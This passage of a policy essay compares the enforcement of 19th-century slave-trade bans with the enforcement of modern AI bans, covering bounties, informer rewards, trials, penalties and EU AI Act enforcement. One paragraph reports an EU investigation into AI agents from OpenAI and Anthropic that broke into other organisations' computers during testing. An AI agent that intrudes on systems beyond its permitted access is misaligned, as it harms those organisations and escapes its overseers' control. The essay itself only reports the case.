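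Parliament first set rewards for naval crews in 1807 (*An Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade*) and replaced them with a flat rate in 1824 (*An Act to amend and consolidate the Laws relating to the Abolition*). It halved that rate in 1830 (*An Act to reduce the Rate of Bounties payable upon the Seizure of Slaves*) and introduced payments by the ton in 1838 (*An Act for the better and more effectually carrying into effect the Treaties*).

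| Year of act | Bounty to the crew |
|---|---|
| 1807 | On enemy ships in wartime, up to £40 for a man, £30 for a woman and £10 for a child; on other ships seized at sea, £20, £15 and £5 |
| 1824 | £10 per captive |
| 1830 | £5 per captive |
| 1838 | £5 per captive, plus £1 10s. for every ton of a ship that was condemned and broken up, plus another £4 a ton if no captives were aboard |

From 1824, crews also received the British government's half of the proceeds from selling the ship and cargo. The Treasury could pay half the usual bounty for captives who died before the court ruled. Officers could be liable for damages for a wrongful seizure. The Treasury could pay these damages, but it kept the right to recover the money from the officer.

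A bounty per captive gives a naval crew a reason to wait until a slave ship has loaded. Under the 1830 rate, a crew would have earned £2,000 in bounty for seizing a 150-ton ship with 400 captives aboard, and nothing for seizing the same ship empty. A naval captain who cared only about money would have let the ship load, even though some captives might die on board and the ship might get away.

Payments by the ton made waiting less attractive. After 1838 the same ship was worth £825 empty (150 tons at £5 10s.) and £2,225 full. Leaving aside any doubt about the court's ruling, a captain who seized it empty was certain of the £825, while the £2,225 depended on catching it later. Waiting therefore paid better only if his chance of catching it later was above 37% (£825/£2,225).

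This was a big improvement but didn't remove the problem. Captain Butterfield's informants told him that he was catching at least 60% of the slavers leaving his stretch of coast. At 60%, waiting was worth £1,335 on average. Parliament would have had to raise the extra payment for an empty ship from £4 a ton to about £7 8s. to make an early seizure equally profitable for him.

The acts set out how Parliament paid officers, but they are not evidence of how officers behaved. Under the early treaties, officers could not seize a ship until it had captives aboard, whatever the bounty was. Equipment clauses later let them seize ships fitted out for the trade, and the number of ships condemned empty shows that many did. An officer might prefer to seize an empty ship because he disliked the trade, or because he did not want to sail for weeks with hundreds of sick people to look after.

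Parliament kept payment by the ton as an option in the 1873 act (Irish Statute Book), which let a commander choose between £5 per captive and £4 per ton. In Hansard, Colonel Sykes put the tonnage bounties for 1863 to 1867 at £136,596, about a fifth of his figure for the campaign's total cost in those years.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake. If a police unit's budget depends on how many illegal images it seizes, the unit has a reason to let an undressing app run for another month. Paying by the number of services closed would be better, but the unit might then close ten tiny sites and ignore the large one. Paying by the ton for captured slave ships was a sensible compromise because tonnage reflected how many people a ship could carry. For an app, the equivalent might be the number of customers it had when the police closed it.

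### Informers' shares in British and American law

Private informers could, in principle, earn much more than Sanchez. Under the British acts of 1807 and 1824, a trader owed a penalty of £100 for each captive, and half went to whoever informed on him and prosecuted the case. For a ship with 300 captives, the informer's half would be £15,000.

To collect the money, however, the informer had to find a trader who was subject to British law, win the case and make him pay. The 1807 act also offered smaller sums that did not depend on the trader's wealth. A person who was not a naval officer and successfully prosecuted a seizure received £13 for each man, £10 for each woman and £3 for each child.

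The United States used similar rewards. An 1807 act set a $20,000 penalty for fitting out a slave ship and gave half to the person who sued. In 1819 Congress offered informers $50 for each African found to have been brought into the country illegally, and naval crews $25 for each captive they delivered. Half of a penalty was worth very little where officials took bribes and juries rarely convicted, whereas Sanchez's salary did not depend on an American jury's verdict.

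### The chance that somebody talks

The number of people who know a secret has a large effect on whether it gets out. Suppose k people know about a violation and each of them reports it with probability q. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^k, so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − q)^k

| People who know | Chance of exposure if q is 3% | If q is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% |
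| 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 26% | 46% |
| 30 | 60% | 84% |
| 100 | 95% | 99.8% |

A reward raises q, the chance that any one member informs. If q doubles from 3% to 6%, the chance of exposure rises by 24 percentage points in a group of 30 but by only 6 points in a group of two. Rewards are therefore most useful against sizeable organisations.

The formula assumes that each person decides independently, which is rarely true. Colleagues share loyalties and bonuses, and fear the same boss. Suppose nobody would report in half of all organisations, and each person in the other half reports with a probability of 6%. The average probability is still 3%, but the chance of exposing a group of 30 falls from 60% to 42%. People may also stay silent because they assume somebody else will report, in which case q falls as k rises.

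A violator can lower k by dividing up the work, so that a technician maintains the machines without knowing what they run. AI may lower k further, because an organisation that gives its programming and record-keeping to AI agents needs fewer employees, any of whom might report it.

Exposure is also only the first step towards capture. If insiders expose 60% of violations and the authorities act successfully on a fifth of the reports, the capture rate from reports is 12%. In an extreme case, New York in the 1850s, shipowners, suppliers, dockworkers and the British consul all knew about the slave trade, but the ships kept leaving.

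### What modern reward schemes have achieved

The best-known modern schemes are American. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above 1 million dollars. By September 2024 it had paid more than 2.2 billion dollars to 444 people. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, generally pays 15% to 30% in large cases. From 2007 to September 2024 it paid informants about 1.3 billion dollars and collected more than 7 billion with their help.

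These totals show that informants can supply valuable information, but some of them would have come forward without a reward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) offers a better test, based on 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% in other industries. In health care, the government is often the customer, and informants can claim a share of the money it recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that they matter.

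Modern whistleblower schemes have some of the same problems as the slave-trade bounties. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Because awards are a percentage of the money collected, insiders also have a reason to wait while a fraud grows, much as a bounty per captive gave naval crews a reason to let a slave ship load before seizing it. The SEC can reduce the award of someone who delays unreasonably.

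Large tax awards have often taken about ten years to be paid. But since 2006 informants in large tax cases have been able to challenge their awards in court, which Sanchez could not realistically do. The United States has also paid people who took part in the wrongdoing they reported. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who revealed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans evade tax, went to prison for his own role and then received 104 million dollars in 2012. Spain would have regarded this as rewarding him twice, but the award also let other bankers see how much their own information might be worth.

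US senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a similar scheme for smuggled chips in April 2025. As introduced, their Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected for export violations and protect them from retaliation. Rewards suit chip smuggling unusually well because warehouse workers, freight agents and accountants all see part of it. But a shell company may be unable to pay a fine, so a fixed payment for each recovered chip, like the old bounty per captive, would be a useful addition.

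### Protection for people who report on AI

The main AI laws protect informants but do not pay them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The biggest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the people who use it informed.

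SB 53 is much narrower than the EU's list of banned uses. It defines a catastrophe as something that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes uses such as emotion recognition in a call centre. Other Californian law already protects employees who report ordinary breaches of the law, so SB 53's main benefit is that employees can also report a serious danger when no law forbids what the company is doing.

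The EU's whistleblower rules fit its AI bans better. Since August 2026, its 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, trainees and former staff who learned of a breach through their work. They can go straight to the authorities, and an employer that then dismisses them must prove it had another reason. The directive does not require governments to pay whistleblowers. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

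Legal protection may not be enough. Of the employee informants whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost much of their previous role. A worker who earns 60,000 euros a year and takes two years to find a similar job loses 120,000 euros in wages. A legal right to compensation helps, but only after a court case. This is an argument for rewards, or at least for quickly paying informants' legal costs and lost wages.

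Companies can also discourage reports through secrecy agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this condition after journalists reported it. American law protects people who reveal trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime, but an employee who has signed a threatening contract may not know this.

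Secrecy law is a bigger obstacle when the violator is a government. British intelligence officers cannot defend an unauthorised disclosure by arguing that it was in the public interest. Some governments also pay for reports on people who talk to foreigners. Since 2017, Beijing has offered up to 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 dollars) for reports of spies. An engineer there who told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre could easily be reported as a spy.

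An AI treaty could require every member to let its citizens speak to inspectors, and Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews in their six layers of monitoring. But a government that wanted to cheat would have the strongest reason to intimidate its staff. Spain had already signed treaties against the slave trade when it imprisoned Besamillas. Offering informants and their families a safe place to live abroad would reassure them more than another promise from their government, though it would help only those who could get out.

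### Who could report in the four cases

Informants can most easily expose the employer using emotion recognition. Managers, technicians and the staff whose voices the software scores may know something, and the staff have their own reason to complain. If ten people know and q is 3%, the chance of exposure is 26%. If a law requires the employer to tell its staff about the software, 100 people may know and the chance rises to 95%, though an employer that breaks the ban may also ignore this requirement and hide the software. Good protection against dismissal probably matters more here than a reward.

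A reward is more useful against a firm that sells sexual images, but the firm may have only two or three employees, all living off the proceeds, and a share of the fine would be small. The SEC's percentages would give an informant between 14,000 and 42,000 euros of a maximum fine of 140,000 euros, perhaps less than a year's wages. A fixed reward could be larger. Contractors, payment companies and disappointed customers may also know what the firm sells, and a woman who discovers a picture of herself can report it without inside knowledge.

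If an organisation rents chips abroad to run a banned model, its own engineers are the most useful informants to recruit, because data centre employees can usually report only that a customer seems suspicious, not that it is breaking the ban. A private company with 30 engineers would struggle to keep the secret for long, but a government agency with as many could keep it for years if each of them expected to go to prison for talking.

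The person making pictures at home has no insiders around him, so k is zero and so is the chance of exposure, however large the reward. If he shows the pictures to one friend, the chance rises to 3%, and if he posts them in an online group of 200 people, the formula gives 99.8%. The true figure for such a group is much lower, because its members are likely to share his tastes and to know him only by a username. Even so, his neighbour is most likely to find out if he shows the pictures to somebody.

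## Why few violators were convicted, and which penalties worked

Emilio Sanchez's reports helped the British navy capture about 30 slave ships, but courts punished very few of the people who owned or sailed such ships. Judges found it far easier to confiscate a ship than to convict its captain. Enforcers of an AI ban face a similar choice between punishing people and confiscating what they use.

### Ships and people in the American courts

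According to HistoryNet, the United States made few arrests for slave trading in the early decades of its ban and won even fewer convictions. Nathaniel Gordon, in February 1862, was the only person it ever hanged for the crime.

To calculate a conviction rate from the number of hangings, one would also need to know how many people prosecutors charged and how many of those the courts convicted on lesser charges that carried short prison terms. The number of captured ships can't replace these figures, because a court could condemn a ship while its crew went free, or give the ship back.

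Few captains were tried. HistoryNet reports that in one six-year period after 1842, the American squadron captured six slave ships, while the British squadron captured more than 500.

### How slavers avoided conviction

The 1820 law that made slave trading a capital crime covered American citizens on foreign ships and anyone on an American ship. A prosecutor therefore had to prove that either the man or the ship was American. Captains prepared for this. A captain could claim that he was born abroad and that he had sold the ship to a foreigner during the voyage. If the jury believed both claims, the law did not apply to him, even if there were captives in the hold. Mikorenda adds in *How the Slave Trade Died on the Streets of New York* that slavers routinely named a foreign member of the crew as captain.

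A sham sale was easy to arrange and hard to expose, because the prosecution had to prove that no real sale had taken place thousands of miles away, and most of the witnesses had taken part in the crime.

The prosecution also had to prove intent. This was fairly easy when hundreds of captives were aboard. If the ship was empty, jurors had to infer intent from water casks and spare planks, and a sailor could say he had signed on for a palm oil voyage. A mixed court could presume that a ship with that equipment was a slaver, but a criminal jury had to be sure that the defendant himself intended to take part in the slave trade.

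Money and local sympathies helped defendants. New York financed and fitted out more slaving voyages than any other American port, and some of its officials took bribes. Mikorenda cites an estimate that Manhattan kept 40 cents of every dollar that Southern cotton earned overseas. Many jurors would have had customers or employers who depended on the South. These ties make sympathetic juries plausible but don't show how any particular juror voted.

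The death penalty probably made convictions rarer. The 1820 law allowed no lighter sentence, so a juror who thought hanging was too harsh could only acquit. Prosecutors also had doubts. In 1860 James Roosevelt, the federal prosecutor in New York, said that the public no longer thought the crime deserved death and that the president would "probably pardon" anyone convicted. President James Buchanan had declared that he would never hang a slaver.

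Severe penalties can't fully explain why so few violators were convicted, because lenient ones were not much of a threat either. Roosevelt offered Gordon two years in prison and a 2,000-dollar fine if he named his backers, and according to Mikorenda both men knew Gordon would serve little or none of the sentence. A milder law would have removed one reason to acquit, but it would not have stopped officials from taking bribes.

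### The two trials of Nathaniel Gordon

Gordon was a sea captain from Portland, Maine, who had already commanded at least three slaving voyages. In August 1860 he loaded 897 people, about half of them children, onto the *Erie* at the Congo River and sailed for Cuba. An American warship, the USS *Mohican*, stopped him about 30 miles out to sea.

Gordon had good reason to expect leniency. His father had faced a similar charge in the same New York court nearly 25 years earlier. He was worth about $80,000 and bribed his jailers to let him out to eat in restaurants. He turned down Roosevelt's offer because he thought he could get a better one.

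When the trial opened on 18 June 1861, Abraham Lincoln was president and Roosevelt had lost his job to Edward Delafield Smith, who was determined to end the trade. Gordon's lawyers used the familiar defence that he was born at sea in foreign waters and had sold the *Erie* during the voyage, and they argued that the government could not prove otherwise. Smith's witnesses said Gordon was born in Portland. Smith also wanted evidence from the two officers who had first boarded the ship, but only one was available because the other had joined the Confederacy. The jurors were free to go their separate ways during deliberations. After 20 hours they had split seven to five for conviction, and the judge declared a mistrial.

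Smith tried Gordon again that November. This time the court kept the jurors isolated so that nobody could bribe them. A sailor from the *Erie* testified that he had watched the captives come aboard and that Gordon was still captain. Justice Samuel Nelson, who sat with the trial judge, told the jury that Gordon's parents were both American, so his birth at sea did not matter, and that there was no evidence of a sale. That left the jury to decide only whether Gordon meant to deliver the people on board into slavery. It found him guilty in less than half an hour.

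The two trials are an unusually good comparison because they had the same defendant, prosecutor, law and main defence, and both took place during the civil war. The isolated jury, the sailor's evidence and the judge's firm instructions were new in November. Nobody can say which of these changed the outcome, but all three are ordinary matters of court procedure, and none required a harsher law.

Lincoln's election and the war had already brought other changes. The new prosecutor wanted to win, and it had become harder for New Yorkers to openly express sympathy for the South. Lincoln also refused to pardon Gordon, though he granted pardons in 375 of the 456 civil cases he reviewed (82%). He gave Gordon only a two-week delay to prepare for death, and wrote that there ought to be "at least one specific instance" of a slave trader receiving the full penalty.

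Gordon's crew received only token sentences. His supporters reasonably objected to Lincoln that he could not kill a man for breaking a law that had gone unenforced for over 40 years. Gordon knew his business was illegal, since he had once escaped capture by dressing as a woman. But when a government ignores a law for decades and then imposes the maximum penalty on one person, his punishment depends mostly on timing. Smaller penalties, applied regularly, would have been fairer and helped other captains better judge their own risk.

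It is hard to know how much the hanging deterred anyone, because within months the United States had given Britain the right to search American ships, and the war was also disrupting the New York trade. HistoryNet argues that the execution helped bring about the search treaty by convincing Britain that Lincoln was serious. A London newspaper did take it as a sign that Lincoln was serious in March 1862, but his government already had strong reasons to seek the treaty.

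### Acquittals in Brazil and Cuba

Courts in Brazil and Cuba routinely acquitted slave traders too. Jurors in Brazil were local men of property, and many of them bought captives or had neighbours who did. When Brazil decided to enforce its ban in 1850, its new law moved the trials of importers from juries to naval judges, which suggests the government knew that jury trials had weakened its earlier law.

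The mixed courts had no power to punish anyone. Portugal's treaty of 1842, as printed in The Gazette, Britain's official newspaper, required the court to hand the captain, crew and passengers of a condemned ship to the country whose flag it had flown. That country was supposed to try them under its own law. It was also supposed to try the ship's owner, the investors in the voyage and their agents, and to punish them unless they proved they had taken no part.

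On paper, this was tougher than American law because it reached investors and made them prove their innocence. In practice, enforcement depended on whether the flag state was willing to prosecute. A government that protected its traders could receive the crew and release them, though Portugal did start prosecuting crews after it signed.

### Why courts could condemn ships

The five mixed courts condemned 567 of the 623 ships in Martinez's figures, or 91%. They had no juries, so local jurors could not let a captain off out of sympathy. The courts also did not have to convict anyone, and no one faced hanging. The ship was already in the harbour, and a foreign owner in Havana could lose it without coming to court.

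The 91% is not directly comparable with a conviction rate, because naval officers risked paying damages for a wrongful capture and so had a reason to bring in only the clearest cases. Condemnation also had some of the problems of criminal trials. A court still had to decide which country's treaty applied, and the *Maria da Gloria* went back to its owner because of that question.

Courts confiscated ships hundreds of times, although this was a mild penalty compared with hanging and the ship was a small part of a voyage's cost. If captives were aboard, the trader also lost them, and they were worth far more to him than the ship. The captives gained at least a legal claim to freedom, which a prison sentence for the captain could not have given them.

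### Why later treaties had condemned ships broken up

Under the early treaties, officials sold condemned ships at auction, and the governments shared the proceeds. A slave trader could send an agent to bid, so a fast ship built for the trade might be back on the African coast within months.

Under Portugal's 1842 treaty, either government could buy the ship for its navy at a price set by an expert, and the country that had captured it had first choice. Otherwise the ship had to be taken apart immediately and sold in pieces.

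Breaking up a captured ship cost the governments money, because its planks were worth less than the whole ship. It also didn't hurt the trader much more than selling it did. If the owner of the 7,000-dollar ship in Robert Shufeldt's example could have bought it back for half price after its capture, breaking it up cost him an extra 3,500 dollars, about 5.5% of his outlay. The stronger reason for breaking up ships was that it kept them out of the trade. To replace one, a slaver had to find another suitable ship, which might take time to fit out.

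### The AI Act's record on prohibited practices

National authorities enforce the EU's nine bans, while the European Commission's AI Office coordinates them and enforces a separate set of duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. These roles overlap somewhat. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes prohibited practices as part of the AI Office's remit too. Even so, action against a big AI developer is not evidence that anyone is enforcing the bans.

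Denmark seems to be furthest along in enforcing the bans. Its digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Telemarketing is a sensible place to start, because the companies record their calls and have a commercial reason to analyse voices. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine for a prohibited practice.

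The EU's ban on tools for making sexual images without consent took effect on 2 December. That day, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited sites offering these tools were still reachable from Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) adds that the tenth site, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. The Commission had also sent Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they prevent the spread of such tools.

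One day is too short to judge a regulator, though the companies had known about the ban since July. The test also shows why a case against these sites could be harder than it looks. The testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated face to avoid undressing a real person. None of the ten sites rejected the image for its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. But the ban covers images of identifiable people who have not consented, and an invented woman is not identifiable. The sites can also point to the box that users tick to say they have permission.

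That consent box resembles the papers from a sham sale. It costs nothing, shifts the blame to someone else, and leaves the regulator to show that it is false. Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators a full view of how the sites handle uploaded pictures, or letting investigators test the sites with real photographs donated by volunteers. The second idea is cheaper and would produce much better evidence. If a site makes a sexual image of a volunteer who has refused consent for one, the ticked box is plainly not a safeguard.

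### The record on general models, and the staff

The AI Office has moved faster on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

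OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought the documents were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents were being tested. Gordon's lawyers similarly challenged whether the law applied, without disputing what he had done, when they said that his ship was not American. The AI Office would do well to get a ruling on the exemption before other developers plan around it.

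Few people are available for this work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Germany's regulator received more than 40 new posts for its work on the Act (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). The AI office in Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, was five months old when the ninth ban began. Austria had not yet named a responsible authority, according to a press release from the country's Green party, which was campaigning for faster enforcement (Grüne, 2026). In March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

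These numbers are a reason to prefer penalties that need little work per case. An authority with 40 people can't run many investigations as long as Gordon's prosecution.

### Fines and prison

An administrative fine is the easiest penalty to impose on an established firm. The regulator does not need a jury or proof of which employee was responsible, and the firm has offices and bank accounts from which a government can collect. A company with 10 billion euros in turnover risks a fine of up to 700 million euros for a prohibited practice. For a small firm with high profits, the cap can make the fine too low to deter violations.

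A fine has little effect on a shell company, which exists mainly to hide or protect its owner. If the company has 5,000 euros, the authorities can collect only that much of a 35 million euro fine, and the owner can register another company and keep running the same website. The shell puts the business in someone else's name, as a sham sale did for a slave ship.

One partial remedy is to adapt the rule for owners, investors and agents in the 1842 treaty with Portugal. A modern version could make the people who control a company pay its fine unless they prove that they had no part in the violation. This is harsh on passive investors, who may find it hard to prove that they were not involved. It is more defensible for the person who receives most of the profits than for someone who owns 2% of the shares.

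Prison can threaten people who own nothing a regulator can take. But it requires an arrest, and the owner of an undressing site may live in a country that will not extradite him. The sentence should also be one that courts are willing to impose, and England's maximum of three years for supplying these tools looks sensible by that standard. If a legislature raised the maximum to 20 years, prosecutors might well reserve the charge for a single notorious case.

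### Taking away computers and access to them

Forfeiting hardware is the penalty closest to condemning a ship. A court could take a computer on evidence of how it had been used, even if the owner was abroad or unidentified. The loss would be severe for a large private cluster, since 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each are worth $300 million.

Most violators do not own a computing cluster. If a court seizes chips that a site rents, the site loses nothing, while the data-centre company that owns them loses a great deal for something it may not have known about. Forfeiture could be fair if the company ignored a specific warning, but without one it would mostly punish whoever held the equipment.

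Governments would also need a rule for what to do with forfeited chips. If they auction them, a shell company can buy them back, just as a slaver's agent could buy back a ship. Breaking them up would waste scarce equipment that works equally well for lawful research. It would be better to take the treaty's other option and keep the chips for public use, such as in a university computing centre, without compensating anyone who took part in the violation.

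Suspending access to chips or cloud services is less drastic and easier to undo. If the regulator made a mistake, the provider can reopen the account the next day, although an honest business may already have lost customers. Suspension hurts an organisation that needs thousands of chips, because few suppliers can replace them quickly, but a site that needs one or two can open an account elsewhere under a new name, as shell buyers in the chip smuggling cases did on a much larger scale.

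### Deleting a model

A court can order a company to delete a model, and American regulators have already obtained such orders. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. An order like this can work when the company trained the model itself, kept it private and would risk too much by hiding a copy.

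Deleting a model is a much weaker penalty when anyone can download it. At least two of the undressing sites that Mantzarlis tested labelled their model as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a court had their servers wiped, the owners could download Qwen again the same day. They might lose their own adjustments to the model, but only if they had no backup.

An order to destroy a model is hard to carry out once several copies exist, even if the model is private. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of being found and destroyed, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is then 12% for 20 copies and about one in 38,000 for 100.

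Seizing a machine can therefore provide useful evidence without ending the violation. Investigators should keep a sealed copy of the model until any appeal is over, since a deletion order that destroys the evidence would help the defendant. The court could also forbid the people involved from using the model again and make any breach a separate offence. A hidden copy would then matter less, because using it would risk another prosecution.

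Images raise the same difficulty. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes and similar material. For 26 members, search engines still listed results from domains that were no longer online, in some cases because authorities had seized them. The brief recommends that search engines automatically remove all results for a seized domain. This would not erase pictures that visitors had saved, but it would stop those results from appearing in searches for a member's name and revealing that such a picture had existed.

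### Which penalty suits which violator

| Penalty | Established firm | Shell company | Person at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Strong if it exceeds the profit | Weak, because there is little to collect | Limited by what he owns |
| Prison | Strong if prosecutors can prove which managers knew | Strong if police can find and arrest the owner | Strong, once police find him |
| Forfeiture of hardware | Strong if the firm owns its chips | Weak, because it usually rents them | Costs him one computer |
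| Deletion of the model | Useful for a private model | Weak if the model is a public download | Weak for the same reason |
| Loss of chips or cloud access | Strong if the firm needs many chips | Brief delay | None |

For an employer that uses software to score its staff's voices, a fine and an order to stop should usually be enough. The company has assets, wants to stay in business, and can do without the software. Prosecuting a manager would take longer and might fail if prosecutors couldn't prove what he knew.

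When a shell company hides the owner of an AI undressing site, enforcers need to use several penalties at once. The regulator could close the site and confiscate the revenue it can trace while the police look for the owner. The regulator need not wait for an arrest to close the site, just as a mixed court could condemn a slave ship while its owner stayed in Havana.

A person who makes pictures of a neighbour has no business or cloud account to shut down. Köver reports that anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model becomes liable for the altered version, but the AI Act's exclusion for personal use may still protect him. Prosecutors would then have to rely on ordinary criminal law. Police can take his computer and a court can punish him, but neither can recover a picture he has already sent to somebody else. A list of the people who received it may be the most useful thing the neighbour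 gets from the case.

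## Enforcing against buyers and suppliers

A slave trader who lost a ship in court could send another as long as planters in Brazil and Cuba kept buying. The trade stopped only when the governments there prevented dealers from landing and selling captives, which British warships could not do. The nearest equivalent for AI is action against the businesses that connect customers with a banned use.

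### How the trade to Brazil ended

Brazil outlawed the import of slaves in 1831, but its governments were unable or unwilling to enforce the law. Traders brought in three-quarters of a million people or more during the 1830s and 1840s, according to Bethell's *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*. The ban mostly moved the landings from city harbours to beaches on private estates, whose owners often bought captives themselves. Local people made a living by guiding the ships in and by feeding, guarding and distributing the captives.

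In 1850 the British government allowed its navy to pursue slavers into Brazilian ports and coastal waters. Only a handful of ships took part, and at Paranaguá, in the south, HMS *Cormorant* exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort. Brazil could not afford a war with Britain, and Martinez thinks its only way to save face was to end the trade itself. It passed a new law that September. The British Foreign Office's estimates of arrivals show what happened next:

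| Year | Captives landed in Brazil |
|---|---|
| 1845 | 19,000 |
| 1846 | 50,000 |
| 1847 | 56,000 |
| 1848 | 60,000 |
| 1849 | 54,000 |
| 1850 | 23,000 |
| 1851 | 3,300 |
| 1852 | 700 |

The later estimates that Martinez uses are somewhat higher, with more than 30,000 arrivals in 1850 and 5,000 in 1851, but they fall to zero by 1853. In both series, imports dropped by more than 80% between 1850 and 1851, a far larger drop than four decades of patrols had achieved.

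Brazil now used its own officials against landings and dealers. When the foreign ministry heard that a Portuguese ship, the *Laura* (formerly the *Rosa*), had passed Madeira and might be a slaver, it warned the justice ministry and the governors of the coastal provinces. Many dealers were Portuguese, and a British consul estimated that 300 to 400 people connected with the trade left for Portugal between March 1850 and March 1851, taking about £400,000 with them. Brazilian consuls kept watching them there. Others stayed in Brazil, became citizens and invested in railways, coffee and banking.

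The *Mary E. Smith*, one of the last slavers to reach Brazil, fitted out illegally in Boston and sailed in 1855. It crossed the Atlantic with 400 captives, but the crew could not find anywhere to land them and began to run out of food and water. A Brazilian warship captured it. Ten years earlier, a slaver that reached Brazil would almost certainly have sold its captives.

Brazil treated the buyers much more leniently. Under the 1850 law, naval judges tried importers, but planters who bought captives were left to the ordinary courts, where their neighbours sat on the juries. Britain maintained that everyone imported since 1830 was legally free, but Bethell explains that a Brazilian law of 1871, which freed children born to enslaved mothers, settled that question in the owners' favour. Brazil had in effect closed the market to new captives while letting planters keep the people they had already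 bought illegally. This probably made the ban easier for planters to accept, but it did terrible harm to those people.

Some British witnesses had wanted a tougher rule, under which the mixed courts would free anyone held on a plantation in Cuba or Brazil unless the owner proved that the person had not been brought there illegally. Martinez doubts that such a power was diplomatically possible.

### Why Brazil changed its mind

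Historians still disagree about why the Brazilian government acted against the slave trade in 1850. In the last year of his public life, Lord Palmerston said that the achievement he looked back on with most pleasure was "forcing the Brazilians to give up their Slave Trade". Brazilian ministers thought they deserved the credit, because British pressure had achieved little until their government became strong enough to control the coast.

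Fear of revolt and disease may also help explain why Brazil ended the slave trade. In 1835 Muslim slaves led a revolt in Salvador, Brazil, the largest urban slave revolt in the history of the Americas. Many observers then argued that importing more Africans was dangerous. Graden's *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* contrasts historians who treat such resistance as a key cause with those who emphasise the skill of Brazilian statesmen. Yellow fever broke out in Brazil at the end of 1849, and many people blamed the slave ships.

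Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, reviews the evidence and doubts that either the revolt or the fever explains why the trade ended. He agrees with Bethell (1970) that British pressure ended it, but gives more weight to Brazil's political leaders and to how its government worked.

The dates mostly support Needell. Imports peaked more than a decade after the revolt in Salvador, so fear of another revolt cannot have been enough by itself to end the trade. The yellow fever epidemic fits the timing better, but one epidemic does not explain why the government kept the trade closed for years afterwards. British warships entered Brazilian ports about two months before the law passed, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

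But British pressure had also led to the law of 1831, which Brazil then ignored. The cabinet that passed the 1850 law had both the will and the police to enforce the ban. It had taken office in September 1848, with Paulino José Soares de Souza as foreign minister, according to Aubert's *A ação naval e diplomática da Grã-Bretanha e o fim do tráfico*. Planters had also bought about 220,000 people in the four years before 1850, so they may have been less desperate for more, though this is only a guess from the import figures.

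### What the patrols contributed

In *The long campaign* (2025), the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan assembled new archival data on how many ships the navy sent and compared the effect of enforcement at sea with the effect of changes in demand. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises the results. At their peak in the late 1840s and early 1850s, the patrols used over 14% of the fleet, a little below the range that Martinez gives. Over the whole campaign they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but Gwee and Tan conclude that the patrols reduced the trade modestly at best.

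The large drop came with Brazil's law of 1850. By mid-century, nearly 80% of transatlantic slaving voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, so closing Brazil to the trade removed most of the market. Gwee and Tan still give Britain part of the credit, because its 1845 act, which let the navy seize Brazilian slavers, helped push Brazil to pass the law.

The navy still mattered. Governments tend to send more ships when smuggling grows, so a patrol can prevent many voyages even while the trade is busy. The same navy also put pressure on Brazil in 1850. Warships seem to have achieved far more by changing one government's policy than by catching slavers in the open ocean.

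Gwee and Tan also studied votes in Parliament on whether to continue the patrols, and found that moral conviction explained support better than economic interest did. This is believable, since the patrols brought Britain no direct economic benefit. But the March 1850 vote was a confidence vote, which makes it an imperfect measure of conviction.

### The slower end in Cuba

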